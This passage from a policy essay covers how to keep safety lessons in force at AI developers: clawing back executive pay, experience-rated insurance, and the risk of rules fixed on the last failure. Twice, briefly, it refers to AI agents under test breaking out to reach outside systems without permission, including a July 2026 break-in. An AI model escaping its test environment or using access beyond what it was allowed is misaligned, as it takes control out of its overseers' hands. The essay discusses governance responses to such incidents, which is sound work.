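a year. In the earlier example, skipping added $2 million a year to her pay, so the threat is only a quarter of what it needs to be. If she lost the deferred pay whenever an inspector found the safeguard missing, with a 50% chance each year, just over $4 million would be enough.

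An executive whose deferred pay is in shares may have more reason to hurry, because shares gain value if the developer wins the race to market. Deferred cash avoids this, although it may be worthless if a disaster bankrupts the company before paying out.

Someone must also be willing to take back executives' bonuses. American stock exchange rules require listed companies to do this after serious accounting errors, but not after safety failures. After a safety failure, the decision is generally made by directors, who may have approved the risk themselves. Courts do not reliably step in when directors fail to act. A Delaware judge dismissed a lawsuit that tried to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the safety problems before the 2024 panel failure, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

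Insurance premiums can also keep past failures expensive. American insurers commonly base a larger employer's premium for workplace injuries partly on its claims over three earlier years, a method called experience rating. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that workplace deaths would have been more than 20% higher without this compulsory insurance. But experience rating can encourage employers to dispute or hide injuries, just as penalties can encourage developers to hide incidents.

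Raising premiums after a failure works poorly for rare events. Suppose the annual risks are the same as before, 1% with the safeguard and 2% without it, and a failure would cost an insurer $50 billion. The annual premium should be $500 million higher without the safeguard. An insurer that thinks the developer is equally likely to have the safeguard or lack it would charge $750 million. After a failure, it would put the chance that the safeguard is missing at two-thirds and raise the premium by only $83 million, to $833 million. To charge the right price, the insurer would have to inspect the safeguard or rely on grades, as the nuclear insurer does.

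### Fixing attention on the last failure

An organization that preserves an old lesson may overlook a new danger or create one. After the hijackings of September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that attackers could not force open. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and flew the airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. PG&E's probation did less direct harm, but it initially focused on gas pipelines while the company's power lines were becoming more dangerous.

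This is a good argument against treating a past failure as a guide to the whole risk, but a weaker one for dropping the old rule, because the old danger usually remains. Hijackers could still break through a flimsy cockpit door, and agents could still exploit an unnoticed route from a test environment to the internet. Europe's first response to the Germanwings crash was to recommend that two people always stay in the cockpit, not to tell airlines to remove the reinforced doors.

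The objection has more force in AI because the technology changes so fast. Even a rule that everyone remembers can lose as much of its effect as a forgotten penalty. Suppose that, as the dangers change, the share of the risk a rule covers halves every two years. If regulators rewrite the rule only after a major penalty, once every 20 years, its coverage will average 14% of what it was when new. If they rewrite it every year, the average is 85%.

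How the rule describes the failure also matters. After the July 2026 break-in, a regulator could require developers to fix the particular software flaws that the agents used, but that requirement would soon be obsolete. It could instead require developers to show that agents under test cannot reach outside systems without permission, and to have an independent tester try to prove them wrong. The second version covers routes that nobody has discovered yet, though it takes more work to check and leaves more room to dispute whether a developer has complied.

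Yearly revision also gives developers a regular chance to lobby for weaker rules. A regulator could require anyone proposing to remove a safeguard to explain in writing what failure it was meant to prevent and why that failure is no longer likely. It could also reserve part of every inspection for dangers that have not yet caused an incident. Inspectors would sometimes waste that time, and a developer with a clean record would probably resent it, but the next disaster may come from a different hazard than the last. When PG&E's monitor began work on the gas pipelines, the company's power lines had not yet caused the fire that destroyed Paradise.
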